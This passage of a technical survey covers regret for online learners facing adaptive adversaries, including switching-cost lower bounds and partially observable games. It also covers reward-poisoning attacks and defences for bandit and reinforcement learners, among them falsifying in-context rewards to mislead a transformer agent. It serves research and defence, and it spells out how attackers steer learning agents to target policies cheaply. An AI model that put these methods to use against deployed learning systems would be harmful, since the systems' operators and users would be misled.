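
The first term is the original algorithm's regret over $T/\tau$ blocks, scaled up because each block lasts $\tau$ rounds. The second term covers the misleading losses at the start of each block, and the third covers an unfinished block at the end. Longer blocks reduce the second term but leave the algorithm fewer chances to learn. When $R(J)$ grows as $\sqrt{J}$, the best block length is of order $T^{1/3}$, which gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

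The bound on policy regret is much weaker than the bound on hindsight regret. For two routes, a million trips and an attacker that remembers one past choice, EXP3 in blocks of 47 has policy regret of at most about 43,000, while EXP3 without blocks has hindsight regret of at most about 3,100. Over a hundred trips, no block length brings the policy-regret bound below 90, so it guarantees almost nothing. The learner can run the method without knowing $m$, but the guarantee fails if the attacker's memory is at least as long as a block.

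### A charge for every switch

The power $2/3$ is not just a weakness of mini-batching. Suppose the attacker fixes the cost of every route in advance but also charges the agent 1 each time it changes route. This attacker needs to remember only one past choice. If the agent sees the cost of every route after each trip, known algorithms that rarely switch still keep regret to order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ for $N$ routes. But Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, prove that under bandit feedback, some sequence of costs forces any learner to have regret of at least

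$$\frac{N^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{100\log_2 T}.$$

In their attack, all routes share a loss that drifts randomly around 1/2, and one secret route always has a slightly lower loss, by an amount of order $T^{-1/3}$. The agent sees only the loss on the route it takes, so it has to switch routes to tell whether a low loss comes from a good route or a low point in the drift. Ignoring logarithmic factors, finding the best route takes about $T^{2/3}$ switches, each of which adds 1 to the agent's loss. An agent that switches less often will not find that route, and its extra loss of about $T^{-1/3}$ on each of $T$ trips also adds up to about $T^{2/3}$.

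If the noise in the shared cost were independent from trip to trip, the agent could stay on each route for a while and average it out, with only $N-1$ switches. An ordinary random walk would prevent this, but would soon carry the costs outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues instead compute the shared cost in round $t$ by adding fresh noise to the shared cost of an earlier round. They find the earlier round by writing $t$ in binary and changing its last 1 to a 0, so round 180 builds on round 176. Every round is at most about $\log_2 T$ steps from the start, which limits the drift. Each switch also separates only about $\log_2 T$ rounds from the rounds they build on, which limits what the agent can learn from the switch.

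Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, had already proved a lower bound of $T^{2/3}/40$, but the losses in their proof could drift out of any fixed range. For two routes and a million trips, the bound for losses between 0 and 1 guarantees the attacker a regret of only about 6, compared with 59 from the bound of $\sqrt{NT}/24$ that holds without a switching penalty. It exceeds the $\sqrt{NT}/24$ bound only after about $10^{14}$ trips.

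*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) determines the growth rate up to constant factors. When $T$ is much larger than $N$, the rate is $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\log^{2/3}(2+T/N)$, so mini-batching is slightly worse than the best possible method. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times at random moments within each block and gives more weight to losses observed near a switch.

Switching charges are especially effective against learners designed for fixed losses. Dekel and colleagues show that an attacker can force any learner with hindsight regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, such as EXP3, to switch actions almost $T$ times, up to logarithmic factors. A charge of 1 per switch then makes its regret nearly linear in $T$. The same lower bound applies to decision processes that run without restarting, since the agent's last action can serve as the state. In the episodic problems with fixed dynamics,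 where regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is possible, no charge carries over between episodes because each one starts afresh.

Seeing every option's loss does not always help either. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, delay the losses by one round. In each round, the agent incurs the loss assigned in the previous round to the option it chose then, plus a penalty of 1 if it has just switched. The losses shown for the current options differ only by this penalty, so seeing all of them gives the agent no more information than bandit feedback. Regret is again of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms.

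### Reactive opponents in partially observable games

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains a better rate for a different class of opponents. In these games the agent and the opponent act at the same time, both actions affect the next state, and each player sees only partial signals of that state. Play consists of $T$ episodes of $K$ steps. The opponent's policy in episode $t$ is

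$$g_t = R(\pi_{t-m+1},\dots,\pi_t),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the agent's policy and $R$ is a fixed response map. The map is time-invariant: the same $m$ policies always produce the same response. Once the agent has played $\pi$ for $m$ episodes in a row, the opponent settles into a stable response, $R_\infty(\pi)$. With $V^\pi(g)$ for the agent's expected return, policy regret is

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V^{\pi}\big(R_\infty(\pi)\big) - V^{\pi_t}(g_t)\Big].$$

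Arora makes two main assumptions. The opponent must be "posterior-Lipschitz", meaning that it responds similarly to any two of the agent's policies that look similar given what it can observe. The game must also be "weakly revealing", meaning that any two candidate models of the world that differ in a way that matters produce detectably different observations within some fixed number of steps.

The algorithm divides the run into epochs and plays one policy throughout each. At the start of an epoch, it finds all the models of the world and the opponent that fit past data nearly as well as the best one. It chooses the most favourable of these models and the policy that does best under it. It first plays this policy for $m-1$ episodes to let the opponent settle, and discards the data from them. It then collects data for up to $2^e$ episodes in epoch $e$, but ends the epoch early if the new data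 contradict the chosen model.

This last check is essential. In Arora's counterexample, one option pays 3/4 on average and the others pay 1/2, but an untried option might pay as much as 7/8, so an optimistic learner commits to an untried option in every epoch. Without the check, each epoch runs to its full length. If there are slightly more than $\log_2 T$ options and ties are broken unfavourably, the learner never tries the best one, and its expected regret is at least $T/4$.

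With the check, and ignoring logarithms, policy regret is at most of order

$$K\sqrt{\beta d T} + mK,$$

where $\beta$ reflects how much statistical uncertainty the learner allows for, and $d$ measures how often a model can fit the past and still be wrong about a new policy. Arora also proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$, which holds even if the agent sees the state and the opponent never reacts. The dependence on $\sqrt{T}$ thus comes from ordinary statistical uncertainty.

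Earlier algorithms by Nguyen-Tang and Arora had achieved the same dependence on $T$ in Markov games, first in 2024 for opponents that respond similarly to similar strategies, and then in *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2025) for larger problems. Arora's algorithm is not yet a practical defence, because the factor $d$ can grow exponentially with the number of steps needed to tell models apart, and finding the best policy in a partially observable problem is intractable in general, even when the model is known.

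The $\sqrt{T}$ bound is consistent with the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound because Arora's opponent can change its behaviour only in response to the agent. If the agent keeps the same policy, the opponent's response settles, and the agent can average out the remaining noise without switching. In the attack by Dekel and colleagues, the costs drift even while the agent keeps the same policy, so averaging fails. The attacker needs both drifting costs and a short memory to force regret of order $T^{2/3}$, because the agent can achieve order $\sqrt{T}$ against drifting costs alone or, under Arora's assumptions, against a short memory alone.

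### What a loss-maximising opponent can guarantee

An opponent that wants to maximise the agent's loss can choose the worst response to each policy the agent plays. It can keep any agent from earning more than the game's minimax value, also called the agent's maximin value, but an agent that plays the maximin policy is guaranteed at least that value.

Suppose the attacker can block one route per trip, raising the loss on it to 1, and knows the probability $p$ with which the agent takes route A. Blocking A gives an expected loss of $0.5 + 0.5p$, and blocking B gives $1 - 0.8p$. The agent minimises its worst-case expected loss by making these equal, at $p = 5/13$, where it loses about 0.69 per trip. Over a hundred trips, the attacker can force an expected loss of at least about 69 on any agent, and this is also the most that an agent using $p = 5/13$ can expect to lose.

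The safe agent has no policy regret against this attacker, since any other mix would have provoked a worse response. Hindsight regret is misleading here too, this time because it is too high. At the safe mix, blocking B every time is one of the attacker's best responses. Route A would then have given a loss of 20 with the same roads blocked, so hindsight regret is 49, although the agent could not have done better.

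An attacker that wants high policy regret can respond in the same way to every mix but one. If it blocks nothing when the agent is certain to take A, the safe agent still loses 69, but the best fixed policy now loses 20, so policy regret is 49. However, the attacker gives up its guarantee on loss, because an agent that tries always taking A will discover the exception. To prevent this, the attacker can attach the exception to a secret mix drawn at random, such as taking A with probability 0.831. An agent that tries one mix after another will almost certainly never hit it, so policy regret grows linearly even though the attacker looks only at the current policy.

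The posterior-Lipschitz condition rules out this trick, because the opponent must also treat mixes close to the secret one leniently. Arora cites a counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang showing that sublinear policy regret is impossible without some such condition. The condition also excludes the exact loss-maximiser, whose response jumps from blocking B to blocking A as $p$ passes $5/13$, but it allows an opponent that responds to a smoothed estimate of the agent's policy. For worst-case opponents, Arora points to other algorithms whose shortfall from the game's value grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

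A defender who knows the game and cares only about worst-case loss can play the maximin policy from the start, without learning how the opponent reacts. To achieve low policy regret, the agent has to experiment, holding each policy long enough for the opponent's behaviour to settle. During these experiments it may lose more than it would have with the maximin policy. Liu and colleagues argue that an ideal strategy for zero-sum games should secure the game's value and also exploit an opponent that plays below its best.

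## Poisoning the feedback of a learning agent

The adversaries discussed so far set the losses that the agent actually incurs. In reward poisoning, an attacker between the agent and its environment instead falsifies the rewards the agent observes. The true value of each policy does not change, but the agent learns from false rewards.

The attacker usually wants the agent to adopt a target policy at a low attack cost. When the agent is a no-regret learner, the attacker relies on the learner's regret guarantee, which holds for any sequence of rewards, including poisoned ones.

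### How the learner's guarantee helps the attacker

Suppose an agent chooses between two options, or "arms", for 10,000 rounds. Arm 1 gives an average reward of 0.9 and arm 2 gives 0.5. The attacker's target is arm 2. Whenever the agent pulls arm 1, the attacker lowers the reward so that it averages 0.4. It leaves the rewards of arm 2 unchanged.

1. On the rewards the agent sees, arm 2 is better by 0.1.
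2. Suppose the agent's corrupted regret (its regret on those rewards) is 100. Each pull of arm 1 adds 0.1 to it, so the agent pulls arm 1 1,000 times.
3. The attacker pays 0.5 for each of those pulls and nothing for the rest, so the attack costs 500.
4. On each of the other 9,000 pulls, the agent earns 0.4 less than arm 1 would really have paid. Its clean regret is 3,600.

More generally, let $R$ be the corrupted regret and $\epsilon$ the margin by which the target looks better than anything else. The agent departs from the target at most $R/\epsilon$ times, and the attacker corrupts the feedback only when it departs. If $R$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so does the total corruption. The attacker does not need to know which algorithm the agent runs.

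The attack switches the best arm on the reported rewards from arm 1 to arm 2, which keeps corrupted regret low. Clean regret is measured against the best arm on the true rewards, which is still arm 1. Because reward poisoning doesn't change this comparator, clean regret and loss rank reward-poisoning attacks in the same order.

A better learner can be easier to manipulate. If the corrupted regret were 400, the agent would pull arm 1 a total of 4,000 times, so the attack cost would be 2,000 and the clean regret only 2,400.

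Changing each reward by more can also reduce the total change. If the attacker reports 0 for every pull of arm 1, the margin is 0.5, and a corrupted regret of 100 allows only 200 pulls of that arm. The attacker changes each of those rewards by 0.9, for a total of 180, and the clean regret rises to 3,920. Raising the reward of arm 2 to 1 instead would give the same margin of 0.1 as the original attack, but the attacker would have to add 0.5 on each of the 9,000 pulls of the target, for a total of 4,500.

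### The mismatch bound

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* applied this argument to reinforcement learning. The victim tries to maximise its average reward per step in an MDP and may never settle on a single policy, so the paper counts mismatches, the steps where the victim's action differs from the target policy's.

The attacker first computes altered rewards under which the target policy's long-run average beats every other policy's by at least $\epsilon$. It only has to check the target's "neighbours", the policies that differ from it in one state. With 100 states and two actions, that means 100 comparisons instead of about $10^{30}$. The expected number of mismatches is then at most

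$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon}\Big(\mathbb{E}[R] + 2\,\lVert V^{\pi^\dagger}\rVert_\infty\Big).$$

Here $\pi^\dagger$ is the target policy, and $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target. An action that the agent can rarely take must lose a lot of reward each time to lower the long-run average by $\epsilon$. Each departure from the target therefore adds at least $\epsilon/\mu_{\max}$ to the corrupted regret. The last term accounts for the starting state and does not grow with time. The two-arm problem has only one state, so $\mu_{\max}$ is 1, the last term is 0 and the bound gives the same 1,000 departures.

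Multiplying this bound by the largest change to any reward gives a bound on the attack cost, provided the attacker leaves the target policy's rewards unchanged. In simulations with four states, the paper compared this restricted attack with one that could alter any reward. Against an agent that plans once from a fixed table of rewards, the unrestricted attack could have a much lower cost. Against an online learner, its cost grew linearly because the attacker kept changing rewards after the agent had adopted the target policy.

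The same argument covers attacks on the dynamics. The attacker can make non-target actions lead more often to the state with the lowest value under the target policy. Unlike uncapped reward poisoning, these attacks cannot always make the target policy look best. If all rewards are equal, for instance, no change in the dynamics gives any policy an advantage.

### Reaching a target as a third objective

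Steering an agent to a target is a different objective from maximising its loss or regret. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, imagine two products that both have the highest possible click-through rate. A fair recommender system would show them equally often. The seller of one product wants the system to show only that one, which would give the seller a large advantage without reducing the system's clicks.

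Steering the agent to a target is a loss objective only if the attacker chooses the target for its low value. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) let the attacker specify either a target policy or its own reward function. The attacker can use $1-R$ as its reward to hurt an agent with reward $R$, or the sum of a group's rewards to benefit that group.

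Liu and Lai's "attack loss" measures how far the attacker falls short of its goal, so a successful attack has a low attack loss. They define it as the number of times the agent departs from the target or, if the attacker has its own reward function, as the attacker's regret under that function. In the two-arm example, the attack loss is 1,000 by the first definition. By the second, with $1-R$ as the attacker's reward, it is 400, because each departure gives the agent 0.4 more reward than the attacker wanted.

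With this choice of reward, the attacker's shortfall and the victim's clean regret always add up to the same total, here 4,000, which is the difference between always pulling arm 1 and always pulling arm 2. Minimising the attacker's regret is therefore the same as maximising the victim's.

Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, use "regret" for both the attacker and the victim. Their attacker falsifies the descriptions of the options rather than the rewards, and learns to trade effectiveness against the risk of detection. The attacker's regret is how far it falls short of the best such trade-off. They prove that this regret grows sublinearly if the attacker can model the victim accurately. If the perturbations are strong enough, the victim's regret grows at least in proportion to the number of attacks, apart from lower-order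 terms.

### Which targets an attacker can reach cheaply

If two arms are unrelated, the attacker can lower the reward from one without affecting the agent's estimate of the other. But many agents generalise, so true rewards for one action also inform their estimates for others.

Suppose a website learns whether to show a full-size or a half-size banner, using a model in which income is proportional to size. The half-size banner earns 0.4 and the full-size one earns 0.8. A rival wants the site to use the half-size banner. If the rival leaves the half-size rewards alone, the site will infer from them that a full-size banner earns 0.8. A few false reports about the full-size banner will not outweigh thousands of true reports about the half-size one.

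In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a test for linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ features describes each state-action pair. The expected reward at step $h$ is $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$, where $\theta_h$ is a vector of weights. The transition probabilities are also linear in the features.

A linear MDP is called attackable with respect to a target policy if, for any no-regret learner, some attack meets two conditions with high probability once the number of episodes $T$ is large enough. The learner follows the target policy in all but a sublinear number of episodes, at every state and step that the policy reaches with positive probability, and the total attack cost is sublinear in $T$.

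The test is an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for altered weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ that make the target look best by the largest possible margin:

$$\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^\dagger_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) &\ge \epsilon + Q^\dagger_h(s,a),\\
\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta^\dagger_h &= \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h,\\
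\lVert\theta^\dagger_h\rVert_2 &\le \sqrt d.
\end{aligned}$$

The first two constraints apply at every step $h$ and every state $s$ that the target policy reaches. $Q^\dagger_h(s,a)$ is the expected return, under the altered rewards, from taking action $a$ and then following the target policy. The first constraint therefore makes the target action's expected return at least $\epsilon$ higher than that of every other action. The second keeps the rewards for the target's actions unchanged, so the attacker alters nothing when the agent follows the target policy. The third limits the size of the altered weights.

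This is a convex program, which standard software can solve when there are finitely many states and actions. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the MDP is attackable if and only if $\epsilon^*$ is positive. Otherwise they call it intrinsically robust.

In the banner example, the second constraint fixes the only weight, so $\epsilon^*$ is $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$ and the problem is robust. If the model had a separate feature for the annoyance that full-size banners cause, the rival could falsify the weight on that feature without contradicting any half-size data, and $\epsilon^*$ could then be positive.

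#### The two directions of the proof

If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker solves the program and reports the altered rewards whenever the agent leaves the target policy. The argument from the two-arm example then applies, with $\epsilon^*$ as the margin.

For the converse, suppose $\epsilon^*$ is negative but an attack succeeds with little manipulation of the feedback. The victim is LSVI-UCB, an algorithm that fits a linear estimate of future reward and adds a bonus for uncertainty.

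1. Since the attack succeeds, the agent follows the target in almost every episode. It therefore visits each state and action on the target's path a number of times proportional to $T$.
2. The total falsification is sublinear. Spread over that many visits, its effect on the agent's estimates for the target's actions tends to zero, so those estimates approach the truth.
3. The agent still picks the target's actions, so it must estimate that they are at least as good as the alternatives, up to an error that vanishes.
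4. Those estimates correspond to altered weights that satisfy the program with a margin of at least 0, which contradicts a negative $\epsilon^*$.

The case $\epsilon^* = 0$ needs a separate, less general argument. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it makes the target strictly best. For attacks of the kind the program describes, that would imply a positive margin.

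"Intrinsically robust" is a weaker property than it sounds. An MDP counts as attackable only if every no-regret learner in it is vulnerable, so a single learner that resists makes the MDP robust. Another learner in the same MDP might still be poisoned with little manipulation. The proof also uses a modified LSVI-UCB whose regularisation (a pull of the estimates towards zero) grows over time, whereas the original algorithm keeps it constant. The theorem does not cover an attacker willing to manipulate feedback in every episode.

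The main theorem assumes that the attacker knows the environment. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also give an attack that does not start with this knowledge. It uses about $\sqrt T$ episodes to steer the agent and estimate what the attack needs. Under further assumptions about the learner and the data, the attack cost is of order $T^{3/4}$. If this attack's test fails, another method may still reach the target.

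#### Tests on simulated robots

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the prediction on three control tasks, using neural networks to learn a linear representation of each. They collected 100 environments predicted to be vulnerable and 100 predicted to be robust, and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | Attacker's target | Attack reached its goal when predicted to succeed | Attack missed its goal when predicted to fail |
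|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (a running robot) | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold still at 90 degrees | 97% | 93% |

The attack cost followed the same pattern. Its growth slowed over time in all the environments predicted to be vulnerable, but did not slow in 92–95% of those predicted to be robust.

Robustness depends on the representation and the target as well as the task. Because training the representation involves randomness, the same task could be vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The theorem also gives no guarantee for the original, nonlinear task. A defender could solve the program for the targets it fears most and choose a representation in which $\epsilon^*$ is not positive, but that representation may leave out a real effect. For example, a site whose model has no feature for annoyance is harder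 to fool about full-size banners, but it will also misjudge them if they do annoy visitors.

### When the true losses change from round to round

Ma and Zhou study learners, such as EXP3, that are built for losses an adversary has fixed in advance. A second adversary, the attacker, sees each loss as it occurs and can change it to another value between 0 and 1 before the learner sees it. The attacker knows how fast the learner's regret grows but not which algorithm the learner uses.

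If the target arm's loss always stays at least $\rho$ below 1, the attacker can report a loss of 1 for every other arm and leave the target's loss unchanged. For a learner with regret of order $T^\alpha$, the number of rounds in which it picks another arm and the total change to the losses are then both at most of order $T^\alpha/\rho$. For EXP3, $\alpha$ is 1/2.

If the target arm's true loss is sometimes 1, the attacker cannot make the other arms look worse than that, so it has to lower the target's reported loss, which means altering the feedback even when the learner picks the target. Against EXP3, Ma and Zhou's attacker reports a loss of at most $1 - t^{-1/4}$ for the target in round $t$. These reductions add up to at most about $\tfrac43 T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, and the number of rounds in which the learner picks another arm is also of order $T^{3/4}$. Larger reductions would make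 the learner pick other arms less often but would require a bigger change to the feedback each time it picked the target.

In one experiment, the target arm had a loss of 0.5 in every round and the other arm had a loss of 0. Over a million rounds, EXP3 chose the target 1.5% of the time without an attack and 98.5% of the time with one. The total attack cost was about 14,500, and the attacked learner's regret, measured on the true losses, was about 490,000. When the target's true loss was raised to 1, EXP3 under attack still chose it in 92.4% of rounds, but the attack cost rose to 114,000.

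Ma and Zhou also prove that any attack that works against all learners with regret of order $T^\alpha$ must, against some of them, change the losses by a total of at least order $T^\alpha$. Their example is a version of EXP3 that learns slowly. If the non-target arm has no real loss, this learner will keep choosing it for a fixed share of the rounds unless the attacker adds losses there that total order $T^\alpha$. A defender can thus force an attacker to make larger changes by learning more slowly, but its regret will be higher when nobody attacks. For targets whose loss can reach 1, a gap remains between this lower bound and the total change made by the best known attack.

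Keeping clean regret low does not always stop this attacker. Suppose one arm has a loss of 0.99 in each of 10,000 rounds and the other has a loss of 1. A learner that always picks the worse arm has a clean regret of only 100, which is within EXP3's normal guarantee. But if the gap between the arms stays fixed as $T$ grows, a learner with sublinear clean regret cannot keep choosing the worse arm.

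Ma and Zhou tested their attack on ExpRb, a version of EXP3 with a guarantee against corruption up to a preset budget. In the experiment where the target arm's loss was 0.5, they set the budget to 1,000, about 16,000 and about 250,000. ExpRb chose the target arm in 98.3%, 89.7% and 63.2% of the rounds, respectively. The attack's total corruption exceeded the budget each time, so ExpRb's guarantee never applied. Ma and Zhou leave defence against target-seeking attackers as an open problem.

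### Poisoning an agent that learns from its context

Some agents keep learning from rewards after training ends. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) is a neural network trained on many tasks to predict the best action from a history of actions and rewards. In a new task, its parameters stay fixed and it adapts only through the history in its input (the context). An attacker can therefore mislead it by falsifying rewards in the context, without tampering with its training.

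In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained attackers with no target policy to minimise DPT's true return, with a penalty for exceeding a budget. The paper reports its bandit results as clean regret, which an attacker maximises by minimising the true return.

Each bandit task had five arms and lasted 500 steps, and the attacker could falsify the reward on a random 40% of the steps. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 167. A non-adaptive attacker, which added a fixed amount to each arm's reward, raised DPT's regret from 11.5 to 59.4. In the experiments with adaptive attackers, which could also use the history of play to choose each false reward, DPT's regret rose from 12.1 to either 82.1 or 97.9, depending on which learner the attacker had trained against. Neither attacker had trained against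 DPT itself, so one that had might do more damage.

Sasnauskas and colleagues' defence, AT-DPT, trains the model and a population of attackers together. The model receives poisoned histories and learns to predict the best action under the true rewards. The table gives the regret of each learner under attackers trained against AT-DPT.

| Learner | No attack | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack |
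|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| AT-DPT, trained against non-adaptive attackers | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| AT-DPT, trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Thompson sampling (a standard bandit algorithm) | 9.1 | 106.3 | 90.2 |

Training against non-adaptive attackers gave little protection from adaptive ones. Training against adaptive attackers helped against both kinds, but it raised regret in the absence of an attack from about 12 to 21. Neither version did better than plain DPT when the false rewards came from random shifts instead of a trained attacker.

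An attacker needs little corruption to mislead a learner with low corrupted regret, but only if the learner tries to do well on the rewards it sees. AT-DPT breaks this link by treating those rewards as evidence about the true ones. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that it also uses what it has learned about typical tasks to discount implausible rewards. The defence can only work if the poisoned rewards still contain enough information to identify the best arm.

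The benefit was largest in a linear bandit, where two features determined the rewards of ten arms. Under an attacker trained against AT-DPT, plain DPT had a regret of 70.3 and AT-DPT had 2.5. LinUCB, a standard algorithm that uses the same features, had a regret of 37.7 under that attack, so using the features does not by itself explain AT-DPT's low regret.

AT-DPT needs a source of correct answers during training. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced the correct answer, the best arm, with the second-best arm in a random 30% of steps, AT-DPT's regret in the five-arm problem rose from 24.2 to 41.2 under a non-adaptive attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 without an attack.

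## Corrupted feedback under a fixed budget, scored on true or corrupted losses

A defender can limit the damage from false feedback if there is a cap on how much the attacker can change in total. The remaining damage grows with that cap, at a rate that depends on whether regret is measured on the true losses or the altered ones.

In the standard model, chance sets the losses and an adversary then tampers with them. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, study this model for the problem that Hedge solves, with $N$ options. A round has three steps:

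1. The environment draws a true loss $\ell_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1 for every option $i$, from a distribution that never changes.
2. The adversary sees these losses and replaces them with altered losses $\tilde\ell_{t,i}$.
3. The learner, who has seen neither, picks option $i$ with probability $p_{t,i}$. It then sees the altered losses.

One option, $i^*$, has the lowest average true loss, and the gap $\Delta$ is the distance to the second best. The corruption level is

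$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i \big|\tilde\ell_{t,i} - \ell_{t,i}\big|.$$

Only the largest change in each round counts toward the budget, so altering ten options by 0.1 each uses no more of it than altering one by 0.1. The learner is given neither $\Delta$ nor $C$.

### Two regrets that differ by at most 2C

Clean regret and corrupted regret use the same choices but different losses:

$$R^{\text{clean}} = \sum_{t,i} p_{t,i}\,(\ell_{t,i} - \ell_{t,i^*}), \qquad R^{\text{corr}} = \sum_{t,i} p_{t,i}\,(\tilde\ell_{t,i} - \tilde\ell_{t,i^*}).$$

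A change of size $c$ in one round changes the learner's loss and the comparator's loss by at most $c$ each. Regret on the true losses and regret on the corrupted losses therefore differ by at most $2c$ in that round and by at most $2C$ overall. Suppose an agent takes route B, which has a true loss of 0.5, while route A has a true loss of 0.2. The attacker changes each loss by 0.3, raising A's to 0.5 and lowering B's to 0.2. The agent's regret against route A for this trip is 0.3 on the true losses and −0.3 on the corrupted losses, a difference of 0.6, which is the maximum of $2c$.

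Ito recommends corrupted regret when the attacker corrupts the options themselves, as with blocked roads, because the learner then incurs the altered losses. When the attacker corrupts only what the learner observes, as with false traffic reports, Ito recommends clean regret. Amir and colleagues give the example of a recommender system with malicious users, whose clicks enter the system's data. The operator cares how well the system serves everyone else, so clean regret is the better measure.

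### How regret grows with the budget

Amir and colleagues prove that Hedge with a decreasing learning rate has clean regret of order

$$\frac{\log N}{\Delta} + C.$$

For corrupted regret, Ito proves a bound of order

$$\frac{\log N}{\Delta} + \sqrt{\frac{C \log N}{\Delta}}.$$

Neither bound grows with the number of rounds, and no learner can improve on either by more than a constant factor over long runs. Ignoring constant factors, with ten options, a gap of 0.1 and a budget of 1,000, the clean bound is about 1,023 and the corrupted bound is about 175. With a budget of 100,000, they are about 100,000 and 1,540.

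The constants in Ito's theorem matter in practice. With them included, the theorem allows a corrupted regret of up to 3,853 in the first example. Hedge's ordinary guarantee, which holds for arbitrary losses, is smaller than that for about the first 3.2 million rounds.

The linear term in the clean bound comes from the rounds the learner needs to overcome false evidence. A budget of $C$ can change the difference between two options' total reported losses by at most $2C$. The best option's true loss is lower by at least $\Delta$ per round, so the true losses offset this change within about $2C/\Delta$ rounds. If the other option is worse by $\Delta$, choosing it in all of those rounds adds about $2C$ to the regret. Amir and colleagues describe an attack that also makes clean regret grow linearly in $C$. One of two options always has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, and the attacker reports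 0 for both in the first $C$ rounds. The learner can only guess which is better during those rounds, so its expected clean regret is at least $C/2$. Its corrupted regret over the same rounds is 0 because both options have the same reported loss.

To cause corrupted regret, the attacker has to leave a difference between the options in the altered losses, but a difference so small that the learner is slow to notice it. Ito's lower-bound attack narrows the gap from $\Delta$ to

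$$\Delta' = \sqrt{\frac{\Delta \log N}{C}}$$

for about $C/\Delta$ rounds, and then stops. Learning a gap of $\Delta'$ takes about $(\log N)/\Delta'^2$ rounds, which is exactly $C/\Delta$. The regret by then is of order $(\log N)/\Delta'$, or $\sqrt{C \log N/\Delta}$. In the example, the attacker shrinks the gap from 0.1 to 0.015 for 10,000 rounds, using 848 of its budget of 1,000.

The effect of this attack on loss depends on how the attacker narrows the gap. Suppose the best option has an average loss of 0.4 and the other nine each have an average loss of 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent picks at random for all 10,000 rounds, although a good learner would do somewhat better towards the end.

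| | Only the reports change | Best option's loss really rises | Other options' losses really fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's loss | 4,900 | 4,985 | 4,137 |
| Best option's loss | 4,000 | 4,848 | 4,000 |
| Regret | 900 | 137 | 137 |

If the attacker can change the real losses, both ways of narrowing the gap cause the same regret, but raising the best option's loss does far more harm.

Ito's upper bound follows from two inequalities. Let $M$ be the expected number of rounds in which the learner does not pick the best option. Its clean regret is at least $\Delta M$, so its corrupted regret $R$ is at least $\Delta M - 2C$. For one version of Hedge, $R$ is also at most about $4\sqrt{M \log N}$. Solving the first inequality for $M$ and substituting gives

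$$R \le 4\sqrt{\frac{(R + 2C)\log N}{\Delta}}.$$

Without corruption, this limits $R$ to $16(\log N)/\Delta$. With a large budget, the bound on Hedge's corrupted regret grows only as $\sqrt{C}$, even though the attacker can make the learner choose wrongly in a number of rounds proportional to $C$.

### Why the corrupted bound is stronger

The corrupted bound implies the clean one. A geometric mean is never larger than an arithmetic mean, so

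$$\sqrt{C \cdot \frac{\log N}{\Delta}} \le \frac12\left(C + \frac{\log N}{\Delta}\right).$$

Corrupted regret is therefore at most of order $(\log N)/\Delta + C$, and adding $2C$ to convert it to clean regret changes only the constant. The reverse conversion fails because adding 2,000 to a clean regret of 1,023 shows only that corrupted regret is at most 3,023, far above 175.

A clean bound can also hide differences between learners. The argument about outweighing false evidence also applies to follow-the-leader, a naive method that always picks the option with the lowest total loss so far. An attacker can predict all its choices. Ito notes that the square-root bound was the first theoretical evidence that Hedge withstands corruption better than follow-the-leader.

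Clean regret does differ between Hedge and online mirror descent, a closely related method. Hedge applies its current learning rate to the whole history. Mirror descent updates its existing weights at the current rate, so early losses keep the high rate used when they arrived, and an attacker can exploit this by using its budget early. Amir and colleagues show that the two methods perform almost equally well without corruption. With corruption, mirror descent's clean regret is at least of order $C/\Delta$ for a fixed number of options. In the example where Hedge's clean regret is about 1,000, $C/\Delta$ is 10,000.

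In some problems the choice of regret definition hardly matters. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) studies a learner that infers a person's hidden preferences from their choices. For example, the person picks three of ten products each round, and the learner tries to recommend three that the person would value as highly. In $C$ of the rounds, the person's choice is not their best one. Regret can compare the recommendation with either the actual choice or the best choice. These differ in at most $C$ rounds, each time by a bounded amount. Regret against the actual choices is already of order $C$ in the worst case, so a further difference of order $C$ changes only the constant.

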